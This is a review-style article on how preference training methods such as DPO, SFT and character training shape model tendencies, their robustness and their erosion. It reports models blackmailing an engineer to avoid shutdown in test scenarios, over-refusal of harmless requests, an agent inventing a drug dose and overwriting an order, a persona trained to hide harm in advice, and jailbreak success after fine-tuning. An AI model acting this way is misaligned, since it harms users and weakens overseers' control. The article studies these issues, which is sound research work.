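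Changing the data can matter a great deal even with the same algorithm. On Gemma 4 31B, constitutions written as statements of character averaged 80%, while those written as procedures ("When a risk is small and tolerable…") averaged 57%. Both Gemma models changed little over the first few million tokens of training, then improved sharply.

### Tests in changed formats

The SFT and DPO recipes trained on the benchmark's own format, a menu of options with numerical probabilities. The constitutional prompts avoided it. Dhoot and colleagues therefore wrote 332 new problems that each change one feature. In some, the decision is part of a longer piece of work, or the model has to act by calling a software tool. Others describe probabilities only in words, or ask the model to divide a budget instead of choosing from a menu. The rates below average these four kinds of problem:

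| Model | Untrained | SFT | Tie training | DPO | Best constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55% | 55% | 57% | 52% | 89% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 28% | 46% | 50% | 49% | 95% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 47% | 85% | 83% | 46% | 77% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | 63% | 83% | 51% | 75% |

On the smaller Qwen, SFT scored highest on the original menus but did no better than the untrained model once the format changed, so most of what the model had learned was tied to the format. The constitution had mediocre scores on the original menus for both Qwen models but was far ahead in the new format.

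DPO's scores also shifted sharply on individual tasks, which the averages don't show. On the smaller Qwen, its score on verbal probabilities fell from 70% to 20%, while its score on dividing a budget rose from 9% to 73%. The training clearly affected the model's choices, but it did not produce a consistent attitude to risk.

In a fifth kind of problem, the gamble is the right choice, which tests whether a model has become too cautious. Both the DPO-trained and the untrained models scored between 92% and 100% on it, but the character-trained Gemma 4 31B scored zero. It also put nothing into the gamble whenever it had a budget to divide, usually in an answer of about two tokens. It had looked like the best model in the study on the menus, but on these problems it simply avoided risk.

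As a side effect, character training also made the larger Qwen prefer smaller, earlier rewards more often. The rate rose from 33% to an average of 72%, compared with 36% after DPO. The risk-averse content explains only part of this increase, since distilling an unrelated character who looks after a small-town mineral collection raised the rate to 53%.

### A default view and the ability to adopt another

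A developer may want a model to favour one view by default and still argue another when a user asks. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) separately measured default collapse, where a model's ordinary answers concentrate on one view, and steerability, the model's ability to follow a different view when explicitly asked.

The study used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two answers that reflect opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six dimensions, the study trained one copy of a model towards each end and tested both copies on new questions, including some from two subject areas left out of training. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both views when asked.

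After three passes of SFT, Llama 3.1 chose the trained view by default on essentially every question, and its steerability had fallen from 88% to 0.9%. It had also largely lost the ability to identify which answer expressed which view, and its score on that task fell from 76% to 11%.

Steerability fell much less when the model wrote its own answers. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full compliance, its score on requests for the opposing view fell from 6.28 to 5.12. At a late checkpoint, it almost never chose the opposing answer on multiple-choice questions, but on average it still argued for that view when asked to write. The near-total loss is therefore partly a result of training on multiple-choice questions. On a second dataset of political survey questions, SFT lowered Llama's steerability from an already low 46% to 31%.

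These Llama results also tell us less about ordinary SFT than the name suggests. The loss divides the target answer's probability by the combined probability of the two listed answers:

−log[ π(y_w | x) / (π(y_w | x) + π(y_l | x)) ] = −log σ( log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) )

The right-hand side is DPO's loss with β set to 1 and no reference model. The Gemma runs used the same loss. DPO can be compared with ordinary SFT only for GPT-4.1 mini, which was trained on the same questions for the same number of passes under both methods, though SFT used a higher learning-rate setting.

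With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely to one view at every β from 0.05 to 2. Steerability depended heavily on β, staying above 80% at 2 and falling below 25% at 0.05. (Dierking and colleagues report the reciprocal of β, so a larger number in their graphs means a weaker constraint to stay close to the reference model.) A developer can therefore give a model a strong default and still steer it to other views, because a higher β preserved steerability and barely weakened the default.

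Their version of RLHF, on Llama, trained a reward model but did not sample responses, because with only two possible answers they could calculate the objective exactly. Weakening the KL penalty raised the default rate from 52% to 92% and made steerability fall faster in multiple-choice tests, but in free writing the models with the weakest penalty were among the most steerable at the end of training. At some settings with a strong penalty, the final models gave the two answer letters a combined probability below 20%, down from more than 90% before training. The objective depends only on how the probability is split between the two answers, so their total can fall, as in likelihood displacement.

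Disagreement among raters did little to prevent a strong default. With the weakest penalty, labels that favoured one view 75% of the time produced a default rate of 93%, about the same as unanimous labels. Labels that favoured it 55% of the time produced a rate of 70%.

Much of the lost ability was easy to restore. Training the collapsed Llama models only to identify which answer matched a given view returned steerability to 95%, while the default stayed on the trained view for 90% of questions. The recognition questions are worded like the steering requests, which probably helped. Still, the quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had mostly suppressed the ability rather than removed it, much as DPO left GPT-2's toxic neurons in place.

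For developers who want a balanced default, Dierking and colleagues add a second penalty to RLHF that grows as the mix of views in the model's responses moves away from a chosen target. They prove that the best policy under this penalty changes how often each view appears but keeps RLHF's preferences among responses that express the same view. In two preliminary experiments, the penalty moved the mix closer to the target while the reward still affected the responses on another dimension.

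### Which differences belong to the algorithm

The algorithms differ most clearly in what the model learns from the data. With SFT, the model also learns stances that nobody selected, while a developer who uses DPO can leave a tendency mostly unchanged by balancing it between the chosen and rejected responses. Both the stance results and Geng and colleagues' experiment with section headings support this.

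The small effect of ordinary preference datasets on values comes mainly from the data rather than from DPO. When the two responses in each pair expressed different values, DPO moved the same models by tens of points. Any method that learns only from comparisons would struggle to learn a value on which both responses agree. The starting model and the KL penalty, which DPO shares with RLHF, make it hard to instil a stance that the model rarely takes.

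The rankings of procedures by strength of effect are much less reliable. DPO was trained with a much higher learning rate than PPO and SimPO when it outperformed them, and SFT had more data and twice as many updates when it outperformed DPO on risk aversion. SFT's lead also disappeared on one of the newer models. A fairer test would compare procedures at equal distances from the starting model, as Rafailov and colleagues did in their film-review experiment. It would also need several model families, since the same DPO recipe raised one model from 19% to 43% and left another at 13%.

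## Whether the tendency holds in new settings, under pressure and after further training

A DPO run can fully meet the method's own metrics without changing the model's answers. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) report a clear case in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*. It therefore helps to check that a tendency appears at all when the model writes freely before asking whether it lasts.

### Good metrics, unchanged answers

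Manacá is a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. Before safety training it complied with almost every harmful request, and its developers tried three times to correct this with DPO. The first attempt used pairs from an existing dataset and led to over-optimisation and no improvement. The second used pairs built from the model's own behaviour, with a good refusal as the chosen response and the model's compliance as the rejected one. After 153 updates with β at 0.1, the implicit reward ranked nearly every training pair correctly, with an average margin of 1.03. The model still refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests, and its answers to four of the training prompts had not changed. The third attempt, on the second-generation model with about 28,400 pairs from other developers, also failed.

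A model can keep complying even after training makes refusals much more likely. The chosen refusals had gained 0.85 points of implicit reward, which at this β makes a typical refusal about 5,000 times as likely as before. But spread evenly over 50 tokens, the gain makes each token only about 19% more likely. If the opening word of a refusal started at 1%, it would rise to 1.2%, and the model would still comply. Menezes and colleagues make the same point without the arithmetic, noting that the margin compares two complete texts, whereas the first token the model picks largely decides whether it refuses.

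Zero refusals out of 16 is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 20%, but even that would be a very poor result for a run with near-perfect metrics. The learning rate was also low for an adapter, so heavier training might have worked.

SFT on refusals did work. The developers mixed 1,539 refusals with helpful answers and general instructions, and the final model refused 97.2% of 218 held-out harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. An earlier version, trained on data with only about a tenth general instructions, refused half of the harmless requests in a small test, so the tendency to refuse had spread to many new prompts where it wasn't wanted. These results don't establish that SFT is better for teaching refusals, because the developers put far more work into its data.

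Researchers can also mistake a change in style for a change in disposition. Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, tried to teach small models to check their work, admit uncertainty and use feedback. An internal draft reported gains from fine-tuning a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 1,085 examples. The model's score rose by 15.3 points on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and by 33.9 points on a model-graded test of how well it handled uncertainty, according to the draft. Sadasivan rechecked both results before publication and withdrew them.

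The coding test had cut answers off at 512 tokens. With a limit of 1,024, the trained model solved 28.0% of the problems and the untrained one 36.0%. On the uncertainty test, the judge had received different prompts for the two models and had treated hedging phrases as a sign of good calibration. With identical prompts, the trained model scored 12.07 out of 25 and the untrained one 12.39. The trained model had also learned phrases like "let me reconsider", but when told that its first answer was wrong, it recovered only 7.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% before training.

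Those figures come from SFT. Sadasivan added a DPO stage in later experiments, including one that trained Gemma 4 E2B on French cooking. In that experiment, the model's coverage of the required facts fell from 45% to 38%. Sadasivan did not measure the effect of DPO separately from that of the SFT before it, so the experiments show that adding DPO did not make the approach work, but not whether DPO contributed to the decline. The largest model tested had about 2.3 billion effective parameters, and larger models may have more ability for such training to draw on.

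### Training a persona

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used DPO to change the free-form answers of models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B towards 11 personas. Eight mostly concern manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The others are a loving persona, one that puts the flourishing of humanity first, and a deliberately misaligned one that hides harm in plausible advice. Each persona has a hand-written constitution of about ten first-person statements. One statement for the humorous persona describes gently teasing the user.

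Training has two stages:

1. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its instructions, and these answers become the chosen responses. The model in training answers the same prompts without the constitution, which gives the rejected responses. DPO then trains on the pairs with β at 0.1, an extra KL penalty and a small SFT term on the chosen responses.
2. The resulting model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as a long biography of itself, and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. SFT then trains it on all 12,000 texts.

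The pairs have the strong, consistent contrast that DPO needs. They also contrast two different models, so the student learns to sound like GLM 4.5 Air as well as like the persona.

Maiya and colleagues measured which traits models prefer without asking the models to describe themselves. They told each model to choose one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, and adopt it without naming it. The model then answered an ordinary user request, and a judge decided which trait the answer showed. From 25,000 answers per test, covering about 150 traits, they calculated an Elo rating for each trait. They call this a measure of revealed preferences because it depends on what the model does when free to choose.

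Before training, the three models ranked the traits differently, with an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving constitution, the average correlation was 0.87. Training also suppressed traits that oppose the persona, although the constitutions describe only desired behaviour. For example, the loving and flourishing personas became less arrogant, while the misaligned one became more argumentative and less remorseful.

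Maiya and colleagues conclude that the models learned the spirit of the constitution and not just its letter. That is plausible, but the constitution was not in the DPO data. The data contained the teacher's answers, and a teacher playing a loving character presumably wrote few arrogant ones. The data may therefore have directly taught the models to suppress traits such as arrogance. Another problem is that the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also wrote the chosen responses. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based grading may introduce bias and circularity, and recommend checking the results with human raters and other judges.

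### Asking the model to drop the persona

If the persona is only a role, an instruction to stop acting should end it. Maiya and colleagues added one of eight such instructions to each of 500 new prompts, for example to ignore any role-play and answer in a way that felt true to the model's real identity. They then trained a small classifier to identify which of the 11 personas an answer fitted best.

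Models given the persona only in their system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Activation steering worked well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. The fine-tuned models stayed in character most reliably on average, and adding the second stage of training improved on DPO alone.

Another test used the conversation itself as pressure. The original, untrained model answered the user's first message, and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more". The scores below are F1 scores, which combine how many answers in a given persona the classifier finds with how often it is right, and 1 is perfect:

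| Model | After DPO alone | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

After DPO alone, a single out-of-character answer pulled some responses back towards the ordinary assistant. It is unclear why the second stage helped so much, because it added long conversations, self-description and more training all at once. A control group trained on 12,000 other in-character texts would show whether reflection matters, but the study did not include one.

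A high score mainly means that the model kept the persona's style. When a user asked where to buy steroids, Llama refused in every persona the paper quotes, whether with sarcasm, gentle concern or a metaphor about rivers. A classifier can easily tell those answers apart, but detecting a caring tone doesn't establish that the model would act in a caring way when it mattered.

The side effects were mostly small. Maiya and colleagues report notable losses on standard benchmarks only for the misaligned persona, whose constitution asks for misleading answers, but their table also shows notable losses for two other personas. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and to 47.4% with the loving one. Both drops are several times the sampling error. However, Qwen's score on another benchmark rose by more than ten points.

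### Three turns of persuasion

Users also apply pressure by arguing. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, built a test called DuET-PD from 2,246 multiple-choice questions, 1,300 on professional knowledge and 946 on safety. After the model's first answer, a simulated user spends three turns arguing for a wrong answer if the model was right, or for the right answer if it was wrong. The user may appeal to evidence, logic, experts, authority or emotion, or just repeat the claim. After each turn, the model answers the original question again.

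Untrained Llama 3.1 8B almost always gave in. Tan and colleagues trained it with DPO in two ways, using half of the questions and testing on the rest. The resist-only data rewarded correct first answers and rebuttals of misleading arguments. Holistic DPO added pairs that rewarded accepting valid corrections. The table gives results after three turns, along with those for a prompt that told the model to be cautious:

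| Training | Right answers abandoned, knowledge | Corrections accepted, knowledge | Right answers abandoned, safety | Corrections accepted, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% | 94% | 72% |
| Cautious prompt | 95% | 99% | 81% | 87% |
| Resist-only DPO | 7% | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| Holistic DPO | 74% | 89% | 14% | 70% |

The resist-only model had learned to stick to its answer whether or not it was right, so it would have seemed robust if tested only with misleading arguments. On safety, Holistic DPO raised accuracy after misleading arguments from 4.21% to 76.54%, and the model remained almost as open to correction. On knowledge questions, it raised that accuracy only from 1.25% to 9.93%.

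The difference probably arises because a model can often recognise a safe option from its wording, but cannot check a fact it doesn't know. Llama answered only 37% of the knowledge questions correctly to begin with, and a model that doesn't know the answer has little to rely on except the user's argument. DPO can reward a model for holding firm when it is right, but cannot easily teach it the facts it needs to recognise when it is right.

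Both kinds of training also raised the model's accuracy on safety questions before any persuasion, from 72% to about 90%. Tan and colleagues suggest that practice with persuasive dialogue may strengthen safety in general. A simpler explanation is that both datasets included pairs that directly rewarded correct first answers.

The test questions were new, but the forms of persuasion were the same as in training, and every argument began by stating that a particular option was actually the correct answer. The results therefore show transfer to new questions and not to new kinds of pressure. Tan and colleagues also caution that multiple choice simplifies real conversation.

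### Training on cases that resemble the test

Results can be misleading when training closely matches testing, as the changed formats in the risk-aversion experiments showed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem at Anthropic. The tests placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. SFT on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Misconduct fell to about 3% when the training responses also discussed the ethics of the situation, and to about 1% with a larger dataset of that kind.

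However, training on these look-alike scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model may have learned how to act in only one kind of story. A different dataset, in which users faced the dilemmas and the assistant advised them, matched the best test result with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million and did better in the audits. Kutasov and colleagues think it worked because it taught the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

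Most of these experiments used SFT and none used DPO, so applying their results to DPO takes some inference. But preference pairs leave at least as much room for a model to learn a narrow lesson. If every pair concerns an AI system facing shutdown, the labels fit "do not blackmail people" and "behave well when the emails mention a shutdown" equally well.

How far a tendency spreads may be predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), which again used SFT, fine-tuned models to show a persona in one subject area and measured how often it appeared both there and in other areas. When the whole network was updated, the relationship between the two rates was often close to a straight line once each rate was converted to a position on a normal curve. For an unsafe persona, training only the earlier layers gave a steeper line than training only the deeper ones, so the persona spread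 more readily for a given rate in its own area. If DPO behaves similarly, a developer could estimate the spread from a few checkpoints, but this would need testing.

### What later training does

Developers rarely stop after one stage of training. Kutasov and colleagues found that their gains lasted through a further round of reinforcement learning. This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly mild because the tasks in that round rewarded harmless behaviour.

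Experiments with tool-using agents are a harder test because the later training had a different aim. Researchers trained four open models with DPO, first for safety and then for helpfulness, on simulated tasks in which the danger comes from the agent's actions. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B made up a dose and overwrote an existing order. After safety training, it asked what the dose should be.

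Safety persistence measures how much of the first stage remains after the second:

(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

When helpfulness training followed safety training, an average of 84% of the safety gains persisted at both β = 0.05 and β = 0.1, with individual results between 64% and 105%. An agent would have 84% persistence if, for example, it scored 2.0 after safety training alone, 1.0 after helpfulness training alone and 1.84 after both. When safety training came second, only 11% of the helpfulness gains persisted at β = 0.05 and 4% at β = 0.1.

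The KL penalty does not seem to be enough to explain the result, even though the safety-trained model was the reference model for the second stage. The same penalty applied during safety training, which changed the models much more, and it cannot explain why helpfulness gains disappeared. The helpfulness training may simply have been too weak to undo much, and the experiments do not rule this out. They also cover only one benchmark and no model near the frontier, so the safest reading is that safety training with DPO may persist.

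Across all the trained models, larger gains in safety tended to come with larger losses in helpfulness, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation. Training on both goals at once produced a result on the same line, even though some of the agents that supplied the data were both safe and helpful. The combined training had far fewer usable pairs, which may partly explain this.

### Why other studies find that safety erodes

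Many researchers, however, have found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), attacks on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B succeeded more often after fine-tuning on school mathematics, sentiment classification or code, and more often still when the data included harmful examples. The paper treats this as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites something the model learned earlier. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other explanations from recent work. One is the shallowness that Qi and colleagues found. Safety may also depend on a small share of the weights, further training may pull a model back towards its pretraining, and some features of the new data may override what the model learned about safety.

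Most of this work uses SFT for the later training. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six methods by fine-tuning instruction-tuned models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity data, then trying five kinds of jailbreak. With 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training data, the models were about equally vulnerable whichever method was used. With several hundred thousand tokens, models trained with SFT and DPO were the most vulnerable and those trained with ORPO the least. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, attacks on the ORPO-trained Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 8.7% of the time, but the model solved only 60.0% of the test problems.

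Another method, inoculation prompting, adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts, so that the model associates such behaviour with being asked for it. This method did nearly as well on safety and reduced problem-solving performance less. Attacks succeeded 9.3% of the time, and the model solved 73.5% of the problems.

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the training objective becomes one of the main influences on safety as the amount of training increases, but their averages support a weaker claim. Averaged over all amounts of mathematics data, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time with ORPO, 8.5% with SFT and 9.1% with DPO. The highest rate was 11.5%, for SFT with a KL penalty, which the paper recommends as protective. On the other three datasets, the rates for all six methods were between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping margins of error.

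The comparison is also not fully controlled, because the pairs for DPO and ORPO included unsafe rejected responses, while SFT received no information about safety. The DPO loss printed in the paper has no reference model. If the code matches the formula, the experiment tested a version of DPO without the term that normally limits how far training moves the model. The same study found that models trained with SFT or DPO agreed more often with statements expressing manipulative or callous traits, but such self-descriptions predict behaviour poorly.

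Several differences could explain why safety lasted in the agent experiments. The later preference pairs came from the same kinds of task as the safety training, so they still included situations where care mattered, whereas a mathematics dataset contains none. DPO also kept each agent near its safety-trained starting point, a constraint that ordinary SFT lacks. Finally, the agent experiments tested normal requests with hidden risks, while the erosion studies mostly count successful attacks. A model can stay careful in everyday tasks while becoming easier to trick.

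Working with tools does not in itself protect a model, since in other experiments fine-tuning agents on harmless tasks made them more likely to carry out harmful ones. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to put the same safety-trained model through several kinds of further training and give every version both kinds of test.

### Models that flag fewer of their own errors

Preference training can also weaken a useful tendency that nobody was trying to change. Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on school mathematics problems. One version learned from correct and incorrect solutions. Another learned from accurate and inaccurate verdicts on whether a given answer was right. Each model then solved new problems and checked its own answers. The last column follows from the other three:

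| Training | Problems solved | Own errors flagged | Correct answers wrongly flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 67.8% | 13.4% | 51% |
| DPO on solutions | 86.6% | 44.7% | 10.2% | 40% |
| DPO on verdicts | 83.6% | 46.3% | 4.3% | 68% |

After training, both versions of the model flagged a much smaller share of their own errors, including the one trained specifically on checking. Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that preference optimisation makes models more confident in their outputs. The samples were small (59 errors before training, 47 and 41 after), so each drop of more than 20 percentage points is uncertain by about 19 points either way.

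The model trained on verdicts raised fewer alarms of every kind, but those alarms were more reliable. This looks like a higher threshold for objecting combined with better judgement. The model trained on solutions missed a larger share of its errors, and a smaller share of its alarms were correct. Part of this may be a selection effect, because a model that solves more of the easy problems is left with mistakes that are harder to spot. A user who relied on its self-checks would still be worse off, because the number of undetected errors rose from 19 to 26 in 350 problems even though the model made fewer errors overall.
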